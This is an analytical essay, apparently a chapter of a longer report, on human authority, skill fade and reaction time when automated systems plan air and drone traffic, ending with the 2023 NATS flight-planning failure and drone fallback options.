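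To change a central plan in practice, people need information, tools and time. A European flow manager can ask for an earlier slot for C but cannot see which slots are free, and software may reject the request before anyone reads it. The drone traffic manager with the ten-second countdown was in a similar position.

A say in the goals means influence over what the software is set to achieve. European flow managers have a small say, because they take part in the daily conferences where restrictions are agreed. But the order of priority comes from EU law, which requires the Network Manager to consult aircraft operators when it defines flow measures, and requires air traffic units to coordinate for the benefit of the whole network. A tower controller who thinks connecting passengers should count can't act on that view during a shift.

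Giving controllers back one kind of authority does not restore the others. Their representatives could help write the priority rules for a city's drones, yet the controller on duty might still be unable to move any of them. A supervisor could have a working override button but spend the day using it to correct plans built around a goal that nobody had discussed with her.

### Answering for someone else's decision

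A person can lose all three and still be responsible for the outcome. European law has a mild version of this. If 80% or less of the flights with slots at an airport keep to them over a year, the airport's air traffic unit, which did not set the slots, must explain why and what it is doing about it. The government must report this to the Commission.

This is less unfair than it sounds, because the tower's duty is only to comply with the plan, not to ensure that the plan is good, and it can comply by refusing take-off clearance to an aircraft that has missed its window. The delay then falls on the airline and its passengers, even if the tower thought the slot was a poor one.

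A drone traffic manager could be in a much worse position. Suppose she may not reject a reroute, has no way to propose another, and had no part in choosing the goal behind it. She is still the traffic supervisor by title, and her login is on the record, so investigators will probably start with her if two of the drones collide. The people who chose the objective function, the spacing and the time limit did so months earlier and do not appear in the flight log. The system formally has a responsible human, but for her it fails the tracing condition, as the ten-second approval did.

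### Why make the plan binding at all?

If tower controllers could ignore their slots, the sector controller would suffer first. A limit of 30 flights an hour works out to five every ten minutes. If controllers at three towers each let one extra flight leave early, thinking a single aircraft would do no harm, the sector controller could face eight in those ten minutes. None of the three would have seen the others do it. Even a legitimate local decision can cause this kind of problem. Pierre warns that cancelling a restriction may suddenly increase traffic in other centres.

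Binding slots also make the day more predictable. An airline that knows a flight's take-off time two hours ahead can plan crews and connections around it, which would be difficult if any tower on the network could reorder the slots.

A binding central plan also makes treatment fairer. An airline with one flight a day is treated the same as an airline with hundreds, and controllers in a tower cannot favour their home carrier by moving it to the front. EU law also guards against favouritism by requiring a report from any country that exempts more than 0.6% of its annual departures from slots. Equal treatment can still be hard on short flights, because a 30-minute delay matters more to a 40-minute flight than to a four-hour one. The manual has a special procedure for relieving short flights whose delays are out of proportion to their time in the air.

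These arguments strongly support a common plan that local staff cannot casually break. They give weaker support for hiding the free slots from flow managers or letting software reject requests that nobody has read. A binding plan also makes every airport depend on the central system, which can fail.

People still set the traffic limits that the European plan is based on. If a local flow manager expects 30 flights an hour to be too many because of thunderstorms, they can cut the rate to 24, and the software will space the slots two and a half minutes apart. The Network Manager can advise against the cut but does not make the final decision. Flow managers therefore have substantial authority over how much traffic a controller has to handle, but much less influence over which flights wait. City drone traffic has no settled equivalent of the local flow manager, so it is not yet clear who would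 set its limits.

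## How controllers lose skill when a system makes the plan

Controllers who are not allowed to change a plan get no practice in changing one, so they can lose the skill. How much skill they could lose depends on what the system plans. Controllers working under European flow restrictions still resolve conflicts in the air every day. A planner that removed all conflicts before take-off, as UTM services aim to do for drones, would leave them far less of that work.

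### Five skills at stake

Suppose two airliners will cross at the same height in eight minutes, and a third is climbing towards them from below. The controller has to spot the conflict, then solve it without putting anyone in the path of the third aircraft. If she had planned ahead, she might have kept the airliners at different heights from the start. Local knowledge helps too, such as knowing that pilots on one of the routes usually ask to turn early when there are storms over the hills. If software proposes a solution, she also has to judge whether it is good.

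Automation can take over part of this work. A conflict alert helps the controller spot conflicts but leaves her to solve them. A central planner solves conflicts and plans ahead, leaving the controller to judge the result. Judging draws on the other four skills, though it may look like the easiest job because the answer is only yes or no. To reject a plan for a good reason, the controller has to see what is wrong with it or know that a better one exists.

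The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) rated controllers highly as problem solvers, provided they have accurate information that stays in view. It concluded that they could clearly outperform automation on problems that need creativity or knowledge from distant fields. That comparison is 28 years old and may no longer hold, but a person's second opinion would still be most useful on these problems.

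### Bainbridge's argument and the cycle

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) summarises her argument that people's physical and mental skills decline when automation takes over the ordinary work that exercised them. People need exactly those skills when the automation fails and they have to take over. More reliable automation can make this worse, because people take over less often and get even less practice.

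Bainbridge was concerned with taking over. A controller who supervises a central plan also needs her skill while the system is working, because she has to judge what it proposes. The loss could then feed on itself:

1. The system makes the plan, so the controller solves fewer traffic problems herself.
2. With less practice, she gets worse at seeing what is wrong with a plan and at thinking of a better one.
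3. She finds fewer faults and has less to suggest instead, so she accepts more plans unchanged.
4. She doesn't have to work out the plans she accepts, so she practises even less.

Good general evidence shows that skills fade without practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which found that mental skills and those requiring accuracy fade faster than physical ones. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and describe a sequence in which people come to rely on a system that works well, stop doing the task, and forget how the process works.

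It is less certain that weaker judgement makes people accept more plans. People often follow an automated aid's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag, a tendency known as automation bias. According to Gan and Gan, experts do this too, and training has not prevented it. A controller who has lost no skill might therefore still accept plans too readily because the system is usually right. Trust also seems to matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 319 office and professional workers, who applied less critical thinking the more confidence they had in an AI tool. But Vu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people who worked with far superior automation felt they were contributing too little and tended to intervene more than necessary.

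The cycle is therefore a plausible hypothesis with one weak step. None of these works follows the same people all the way round it.

### Skill as a reserve

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, modelled a workplace in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. In air traffic, the errors might be conflicts left in the central planner's plan, and the checker might be a separate program that looks for them.

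Their equation for the share of errors caught, in simplified form, is:

**share caught = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)**

B is what people would notice without special training, K is the controllers' skill, and G is what the checker adds. In the paper's example, G drops to zero when the checker fails. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. The number 1.645 sets the false alarm rate for people and checker together at 5% of sound plans. Without this limit, a controller could catch every error by rejecting every plan.

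Skill changes over time:

**K next period = q × K + u**

Here q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next, and u is what practice and training add.

With Gan and Gan's illustrative values, a team with B = 0.25, K = 2.46 and G = 6.25 catches 91% of errors with the checker and 50% without it. If all practice and training stop and the team loses 15% of its remaining skill each period, then after eight periods it catches 85% with the checker and 25% without it. A manager who looked only at everyday results would see a drop of six percentage points and miss that the share of errors the team catches without the checker had halved.

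The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for. In the two-period version of the model, it chooses u to minimise:

**C(u) + β × R × (expected share of errors missed next period)**

C(u) is the cost of practice and training, R is the harm done by missed errors, and β is a slight discount on the future. The expected share allows for the chance that the checker will be unavailable. A better checker catches more of the errors that a skilled person would have caught, so extra skill prevents less harm while the checker works, and the organisation therefore pays for less practice and training.

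Gan and Gan also solved a longer-running version for three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. The outage begins after the checker has worked normally for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while checker works | Caught as outage begins | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
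| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker is still better off overall, missing 8.8% of errors in the long run, against 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During outages, though, it misses 41.3%, against 23.0%. This happens even though the decision-makers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from errors. If the organisation with the middle checker bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep much less skill and catch 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. A company that plans a city's drone traffic could be in that position if residents and other operators bore most of the harm from its mistakes.

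Training that starts after a failure may come too late. If new training takes L periods to have any effect, the organisation must start the outage with a skill level of at least K* ÷ q^(L−1), where K* is the skill it needs throughout the outage and q is the fraction of skill kept each period. The Straits Times' *Behind every flight* reports that training a controller in Singapore takes about a year and a half, including six months in a simulator. If skill faded by 10% a quarter (an invented rate), the organisation would need to start with about 1.7 times K* to cover those six quarters. This probably overstates what most teams need, because an experienced controller who is out of practice should recover faster than a beginner learns, and handling traffic during the outage is also practice.

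Gan and Gan chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the 21.5% is not a forecast for any control centre. They assume that people notice when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common whether or not it works. They also treat the person and the checker as independent sources of evidence, which would be wrong if, for instance, both relied on the same faulty weather data. A better tool need not reduce the investment in skill if it makes expertise more valuable. The model leaves out automation bias, so it covers the loss of practice and its effect on judgement, but not how weaker judgement leads to readier acceptance.

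### What controllers say

The evidence closest to traffic control comes from Hendrikse's (2025) doctoral thesis in law at the University of Cape Town, *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*. Hendrikse had worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, where she helped to replace outdated systems. Her thesis comb 	ines a review of human-factors research, an analysis of aviation law and a survey of controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates.

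Her accounts differ on who reported the loss of manual skills. In the thesis abstract, her source for "diminishing manual skills" is the earlier research she reviewed. In the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), she says that the controllers themselves reported the loss, and she repeats this in an August 2026 article on allAfrica. Both could be true if the controllers reported what the literature had led her to expect. But neither the announcement nor the article gives the number of controllers who took part or the share who reported losing skills. The survey was qualitative, so even a clear majority would show only what controllers believe about their skills, and she would have had to test them to measure a loss.

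The abstract does attribute other findings to the survey. Controllers said that their workload rises significantly when automation fails, and that they follow procedures, even inaccurate ones. Most did not trust AI, and none could say how air traffic management already uses it. Checking more plans could slow the cycle, but distrust might not lead controllers to do it. If they follow procedures they know to be inaccurate, they might just as readily accept plans they distrust.

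In the allAfrica article, Hendrikse adds that controllers who rely too heavily on automation may no longer have the experience to control traffic "procedurally" when the automation fails. Procedural control means separating aircraft without radar, using the positions and times that pilots report. She also writes that most respondents used workarounds, such as manual interventions, to get around their systems' limits, and that this had led to incidents in which aircraft came too close together. The workarounds suggest that these controllers still got some practice at solving problems themselves.

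The article opens by reporting that South African general aviation accidents rose 69% and incidents rose 77% in 2021–2022 from the previous year. These figures prompted her research and do not come from the survey. They are weak evidence about controllers' skill, because general aviation is mostly private and light aircraft, and the rise may partly reflect a return to flying after the pandemic.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

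Airline pilots have worked with a high degree of automation for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a 2014 paper by Casner, Geven and colleagues, examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator under three conditions: with the automation on, by hand, and by hand using only raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error, such as straying too far from the required speed, altitude or course.

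*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Margondai and colleagues also list diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next among the skills that weakened.

Other studies cast doubt on Casner's finding that pilots' manual skills hold up. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their licence. Flying on basic instruments also takes mental work, so this may not contradict Casner's result. A 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann is harder to reconcile with it. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan report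 that recent flying practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school. Physical skill may therefore need regular practice too.

Mental skills matter more for controllers than for pilots, because controllers don't fly the aircraft and spend nearly all their time tracking positions, predicting conflicts and deciding what to do next. If Casner and colleagues are right about which skills fade, more of a controller's skills are at risk than a pilot's. This inference from a different job may exaggerate the danger for controllers today, because en-route controllers still separate aircraft by hand throughout their shifts, while pilots can leave the autopilot on for most of a flight.

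### A disputed result from medicine

Colonoscopy is like plan-checking in that the doctor looks for something easy to miss, and software can point it out. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI assistance. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after.

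Margondai and colleagues list several published criticisms of the study that make it less certain the doctors had lost skill. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking while withdrawing the instrument. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though a real loss of skill should probably have affected both. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this kind of AI assistance did not improve detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it.

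The doctors may also have made less effort when the AI was off. Gan and Gan note that the study cannot separate this from lost skill, and a traffic study would face the same problem. If controllers missed more conflicts after a year with a central planner, they might have forgotten how to find them or just stopped looking so hard. A short period of practice could help tell the two apart, because controllers who have only fallen out of the habit should recover quickly.

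Gan and Gan suggest a more reliable study design, in which researchers give teams the checking tool in random order and periodically test everyone without it. Easier cases or a general change over time would then be much less likely to explain differences between early and late adopters. Researchers could also give extra training to some teams, chosen at random, to see whether it prevents the decline.

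### Managers who never learned to do it by hand

Bainbridge assumes that people had the skill in the first place. Controllers learn to separate aircraft before a central planner does it for them, but drone traffic managers may never learn to separate drones. Software has kept drone flights apart from the start, so the managers have no manual skill to lose unless someone teaches them.

The first managers might be former controllers with skills from crewed traffic, but their successors could come straight from a course in operating the software. Sellen and Horvitz argue that people come to understand a system implicitly by working with it hands-on over time and learning how their actions affect the result. Someone who only approves routes gets little of this practice. She may know which button moves a group of drones but not why the new corridor will be overcrowded ten minutes later.

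In the model, people who start with no skill and no checker catch only 12.6% of errors at the 5% false-alarm rate. The organisation with the strongest checker catches 21.5%, even after letting most of its skill go. The exact figures come from invented values, but the two situations do differ in kind. A control centre that lets skills fade still has people who once had them and can probably regain them. A new drone traffic service would have to decide what skill its controllers need and then build it from nothing, perhaps in a simulator.

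A lack of manual skill would also be harder to notice in drone traffic managers. Budzyń and colleagues could compare doctors before and after AI arrived, but there is no period before automation in which to measure these managers. Managers who never had manual skill also couldn't report losing it in a survey. An authority would have to set a standard from scratch and test managers against it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran an experiment, cited by Gan and Gan, in which people learned to use a programming library. AI assistance could affect what they learned, depending on how they used it. This suggests that managers trained on the automated system can still learn to understand traffic, but that the kind of training matters. The evidence is indirect, since drone traffic may be harder or easier to learn this way than programming.

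### Whether supervisors need the old skills at all

A drone company could reply that this loss of skill does not matter, because supervisors need to know how the software works, recognise its typical failures, and set priorities. Practising manual separation would take time away from that, and it would not prepare them to take over, because there would be far too many drones to separate by hand.

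The reply is right about drones, and requiring manual separation as a fallback for a whole city's drones would make little sense. The reply is much less convincing for crewed traffic, where controllers may have to separate the aircraft themselves if the planner fails.

The best evidence that people can safely give up an old skill comes from calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills, including problem solving. But a student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be different because it also does the composing, though they call this a hypothesis with little support so far. A central planner, though not generative AI, raises a similar concern because it works out the whole plan, including the part a supervisor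 would have to understand to criticise it.

The pilots provide a more direct test. Their long experience of supervising automation did not preserve their ability to track the aircraft's position without a map. One could argue that this loss is harmless as long as the map works. For a traffic supervisor, that depends on whether she can judge a plan without being able to make one, which the pilot study did not examine.

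An experiment could test whether drone traffic managers need practice at solving traffic problems by hand. Researchers could teach one group of trainees to solve small problems manually, and spend the same number of hours training another group to supervise the software. Both groups would then judge the same unfamiliar plans, some with planted faults, and the researchers would count missed faults and false alarms. If the group trained only as supervisors did as well as the other, managers would have little need for the manual skill. If it did worse, manual practice would be useful even though managers would never separate a city's drones themselves.

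The test would have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound plans would distinguish someone who catches half the faults from someone who catches nine in ten. That many plans would not be enough to detect the loss of skill that occurs over a single period in the model. To detect a slow decline, an authority would need more plans, longer gaps between tests, or pooled results from many managers.

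## Whether a supervisor can step in on time, and what happens when the system fails

Even a drone traffic manager with all the necessary skill can act too late. Whether she acts in time depends on how soon two drones will come too close and how long her decision takes to change their paths.

### Two drones, 600 metres apart

The time available is:

**(distance between the drones − required separation) ÷ closing speed**

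Suppose two delivery drones are flying straight at each other, each at 15 metres a second, about the slowest cruising speed in the FAA's delivery assessment. The rules require them to stay at least 150 metres apart. They close at 30 metres a second, so if the system alerts the supervisor when they are 600 metres apart, she has (600 − 150) ÷ 30 = 15 seconds before they reach that minimum.

The time needed is the sum of everything that has to happen after the alert:

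| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 4 |
| Understanding which drones it concerns and where they are going | 6 |
| Deciding what to do | 5 |
| Sending the command | 2 |
| The drones' manoeuvre | 5 |
| Total | 22 |

She is seven seconds late. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, including the separation distance.)

The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because the drones close more slowly once they start to brake. When her command reaches them after 17 seconds, they are 90 metres apart. If both brake at 3 metres per second squared, they stop 15 metres apart, a tenth of the required distance. If only one brakes, they collide. At 60 knots each, the top of the FAA's range, she would have started with only about 7 seconds.

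An earlier alert would help most. To gain her 22 seconds, the supervisor needs the alert when the drones are 810 metres apart. To have a full two minutes, she would need it at 3.75 kilometres. Software that has both planned routes can predict conflicts that far ahead. But a gust or a slow delivery can make a two-minute prediction wrong, so she would also get more false alarms.

Eleven seconds may well be too short to understand a conflict and decide what to do. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* reports that only 8 of 24 participants resolved a conflict labelled "easy" in simulated airliner traffic. Those eight looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for the other sixteen participants. Thirteen participants resolved a harder conflict between three aircraft, after looking for 69 seconds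 on average. Participants could spread their glances over the whole approach, so these totals are not reaction times, and airliners under the 5-mile rule give people longer to look. Still, the results suggest that working out a conflict takes much more attention than answering an alarm.

### More alerts than minutes

The calculation so far assumes that the supervisor is free when the alert arrives, but even infrequent alerts from each drone can keep her busy if she watches many drones. Suppose, again for illustration, that she watches 200 drones, each drone raises one alert every two flight hours, and each alert takes her a minute. She would get 100 alerts an hour, which is 100 minutes of work, and fall further behind every hour.

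With 120 drones, she would be busy every minute of the hour. But 120 is far too many if some alerts are urgent, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. With 40 drones, she would be free two-thirds of the time. Yet if alerts come at random and she takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 15 seconds before she can start on one, which is all the time she had for the two drones above. For an average wait of 5 seconds, she could supervise only about 17 drones.

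Sorting alerts by urgency would raise these numbers, since conflicts need an immediate response but a low battery can usually wait a minute. Software that handles the most urgent alerts by itself would also raise them.

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run the "fan-out". In the formula that *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* discusses, it depends on two times:

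**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance. A drone that needs one minute of attention in every 120 has a neglect time of 119 minutes, so the fan-out is 119 ÷ 1 + 1 = 120, the same limit as before. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses a related measure, activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. The distinction matters for drones because a drone may be able to fly by itself for an hour in conditions where nobody would want to leave it unwatched.

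The formula is better for comparing designs than for setting staff numbers. It shows, for instance, that halving the time an alert takes helps almost as much as halving the number of alerts. But it uses averages and leaves out the queue. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team also depends on how much the two times vary and on the order in which the person attends to the robots. In its simulations, the largest team was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate.

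More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits how many robots one person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The two results can both hold if good scheduling raises the number of robots a person could manage but people fall short of it. A drone authority would be safer treating the formula's result as a maximum.

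Delivery companies already have one person watching several drones. Wing has opened remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas area, where its pilots oversee "multiple simultaneous flights across entire service areas". The company says individual flights need no human interaction because the system plans the routes, checks its own health and responds to problems. In Dallas Innovates' *Flytrex To 'Vastly Expand' DFW Drone Deliveries*, Flytrex's chief executive, Yariv Bash, describes a similar arrangement, in which staff monitor fleets from central command centres instead of observers posted around the delivery zones. "Multiple" and "fleets" could mean five drones or fifty, and the calculations above give very different results for each.

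Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries near Dallas in January and February, or about nine an hour if spread evenly over fifteen-hour days. At 10 to 40 minutes a trip, an average of between 1.5 and 6 drones were in the air at once, counting both companies and both sites. Some moments must have been busier, but the companies' claim of two months without an airspace conflict, which DroneDJ (2026) repeats, is weak evidence about whether one person could supervise 200 drones.

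### Stepping in after only watching

The supervisor's 22-second figure also applies only if she has been following the traffic. If she has only been watching it run smoothly, she may be out of the loop, meaning she no longer knows the situation well enough to take over. This can happen within a single shift, even if her skills are intact.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people making navigation decisions with help from an expert system. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and this delay was associated with a poorer grasp of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the answer. If that is right, a better display would not be enough, because the supervisor also needs something to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999),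 by Endsley and David Kaber, explored levels between manual work and full automation as a way to keep people involved.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test with simulated air traffic. They trained 204 students to spot conflicts between aircraft at the same height and resolve them by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The sector usually held about eight aircraft. Half the students then worked with software that highlighted every pair on converging paths at the same height, leaving the students to judge which pairs were in conflict and act. The other half had software that resolved conflicts by itself. Over three half-hour sessions, both versions dealt correctly with 24 conflicts and missed the same six.

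Students whose software normally did everything took 12.1 seconds longer than students with less automation to resolve the conflicts the software missed. Both groups resolved about the same number of these conflicts, but the group with less automation raised more false alarms.

A twelve-second delay would use up most of the fifteen seconds in the drone example. The figure should not go straight into the table above, because the simulated airliners gave people more time and so perhaps less reason to hurry. The participants were also students with a few hours' practice. On the other hand, their software failed every fifteen minutes on average, and they knew it could. A real supervisor might see no failure for months, so her delay could easily be longer.

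Both groups also did worse under strain. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software had missed. Each extra point of fatigue made them 1.4 times less likely. In principle, a traffic system could respond to such ratings by giving a tired supervisor fewer drones. But Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce several results from their earlier study, including one in which growing trust in the software made people slower, so these numbers are not yet reliable enough to base a staffing rule on.

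Experienced controllers have trouble with faulty aids as well. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, when the tool was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the tool was sometimes wrong, and controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. The finding concerns one type of miss in a simulator, so it doesn't show how often this would happen at work, but it makes it harder to attribute the students' delay to inexperience alone.

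Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation tends to improve routine performance and lower workload but makes recovery from failures worse. They also note exceptions, such as flight simulator experiments from 1977 and 1981 in which people who watched an automated jet noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner than people who flew it by hand. People who aren't flying have more attention left for the instruments. This advantage probably depends on having few instruments to watch and a reason to keep looking. But in *The unseen hand*, Marchbank reports a warning about remote drone operations from Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, that people monitor automation poorly when little is happening and that an emergency can then startle them.

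### The industry's case for avoiding manual steps

Many drone companies conclude that people should be involved in the process as little as possible, or not at all. In CANSO's *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, Andres Van Swalm, chief executive of Unifly, argues that drones are digital by nature, so designers should avoid manual processes and human coordination wherever possible: "If a process cannot be automated, it will not scale safely." He expects that adding routine drone tasks to controllers' already complex, demanding work would make flying less safe. He also doesn't consider restricting drone flights a safe alternative, because the demand would remain and some operators would fly illegally, where no traffic system can detect them.

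Unifly sells UTM software, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The timings still support him on separating individual drones, because a person who needs 22 seconds cannot be the safeguard in a 15-second encounter, and an approval step would only delay the software. His point about illegal flights is harder to assess because he offers no figures.

His argument is much weaker as a case against human decisions in general. The short deadline applies to two drones that are already on course to meet, and a person can act earlier, with time to think. If a supervisor sees at two o'clock that a football crowd will leave the stadium at four, she has two hours to close the airspace over the surrounding streets, so the decision doesn't depend on her reactions. Software can then plan every later flight around the closure.

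She can also act on many drones at once. Suppose fifty drones are using a corridor when a crane starts to swing into it. If she instructed each drone separately, at a minute each, she would need most of an hour. She can instead close the corridor with one instruction, which takes a minute, and software works out the fifty routes. Van Swalm himself praises a similar tool in U-space, where, he explains, a controller can activate a temporary no-fly zone with a single action, and all the drones inside automatically land or leave. He also calls for human oversight of AI in aviation and for systems that can explain their decisions.

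The two sides therefore disagree about less than his slogan implies. Both can accept having software keep the drones apart and people close airspace. They can still disagree about who sets priorities and who may refuse a plan, which can't be decided from reaction times.

Group commands also carry risks. A mistake affects fifty drones instead of one, and if the corridor is crowded, there may be nowhere nearby to put them. Before confirming a group command, the supervisor would need to see how many drones will move, where they will go and whether there is room. The ten-second approval screen described earlier, for rerouting fourteen drones at once, showed her only the new routes.

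### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

A traffic system can also fail altogether. On a public holiday in August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for British controllers stopped working. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the failure. NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the United Kingdom, receives flight plans from EUROCONTROL. Its software finds the part of each route that crosses UK airspace and sends that part to the controllers' workstations.

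At 08:32, NATS's software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's route included a waypoint, or named position, with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. EUROCONTROL's system had added further waypoints, as it normally does, including Deauville in France, which has the same code. NATS's software searched the longer list for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, then accepted Deauville because "DVL" was. But that entry referred to Devil's Lake, so the flight appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

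The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false information could reach the controllers. A backup took over immediately, ran the same software on the same flight plan, and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

NATS's specification had required the software to cope with duplicate waypoints, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. The system had processed over 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances occurred.

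Staff began to enter flight data by hand, using seven terminals meant for correcting the occasional rejected plan. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. The workstations already held data for the next four hours, but this became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route. Staff therefore used most of their capacity to update data for flights in the air, and left those on the ground waiting.

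NATS and EUROCONTROL restricted departures to keep traffic at a level people could manage. From 11:00 they allowed 360 flights an hour into UK airspace. They cut this to 60 soon after noon and to 30 at 13:00.

Restarting the software did not help, because another system kept sending it the same flight plan. The on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. More than four hours passed before anyone asked the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS began to ease the restrictions at 15:24 and had lifted them all by 18:03.

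The disruption lasted much longer, and some people did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it affected over 700,000 passengers, of whom about 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 waited more than three hours. The review panel estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

The panel knew of no safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. Controllers could keep separating aircraft because they had always done this themselves, using information from the software that failed. The fallback protected safety but reduced capacity. If a central planner had been keeping the aircraft apart, the same outage would have tested the controllers' own skill at separating them.

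The panel also pressed NATS on whether more staff could have kept the traffic moving. NATS replied that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. It expected that much typing to introduce more errors, and airlines file even more changes on disrupted days. The panel accepted that manual work on this scale was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

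The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel made 34 recommendations. It wants NATS to review how it could keep more airspace open during a failure, match the engineers on site to the amount of traffic, and warn airlines and airports sooner. It also asks NATS to review its software testing and its policy on when a backup should run different software from the main system. The panel recommends that the industry regularly rehearse major incidents and that the regulator, when choosing which new systems to audit, consider how much capacity a fallback would leave. It also concluded that the system should have been designed to set aside the one flight plan that caused trouble and continue processing the rest.

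### Fallbacks that suit drones

A drone traffic system could fail in the same way if its backup planner stopped on the same bad input as the main one, but it has some advantages over NATS. If the planner had already removed the conflicts between flight plans, every drone in the air would still have a usable plan when the planner stopped. These plans would become outdated, like the data in the British workstations, as wind and slow deliveries put drones behind schedule. But delivery flights are short, so many would end before their plans were badly out of date.

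Four fallbacks make use of this, and none of them requires a person to steer:

| Fallback | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping departures | A rule that no drone launches without fresh approval | Does nothing for drones already flying |
| Holding position | Clear air and enough battery | Lasts only minutes, and many winged drones must circle |
| Landing | Suitable places close to the route | People, roads and other drones may be in the way |
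| On-board avoidance | Sensors or position signals from other aircraft | One drone's escape may lead it towards another |

Stopping departures comes first because it reduces every later problem. If flights take 40 minutes and have been leaving at a steady rate, half the drones in the air will be back within 20 minutes of the last launch. If each launch needs fresh approval, departures stop automatically when the planner fails. The British restrictions also held back departures, but airliners already on their way from America had hours left to fly.

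The right response for drones in the air depends on how the planner has failed. If it has stopped, they can usually finish their flights on the last approved plan, with on-board avoidance for any that drift off schedule. If it has sent out faulty routes, they should not continue and may need to hold or land. Holding gives time to find out which failure has occurred, but the system would have to use it sparingly, because a hundred hovering drones would run down their batteries together and might all need to land within the same few minutes.

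Landing can be the most dangerous choice for people below. Van Swalm points out that at low altitude the risk on the ground can be higher than the risk in the air, for example over a busy highway. Each drone therefore needs a list of suitable landing places before it takes off, and should carry the list on board because it may lose contact with the ground when it has to land. Hobbs stresses that no radio link works all the time and that remote pilots have to be ready to lose it.

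On-board avoidance has the best chance of preventing a collision in the last 15 seconds. It skips the alert, the human judgement and the radio command, which together took 17 of the 22 seconds in the example. But it detects only nearby traffic and can't coordinate diversions across a city. Without common rules, two drones could also dodge to the same side.

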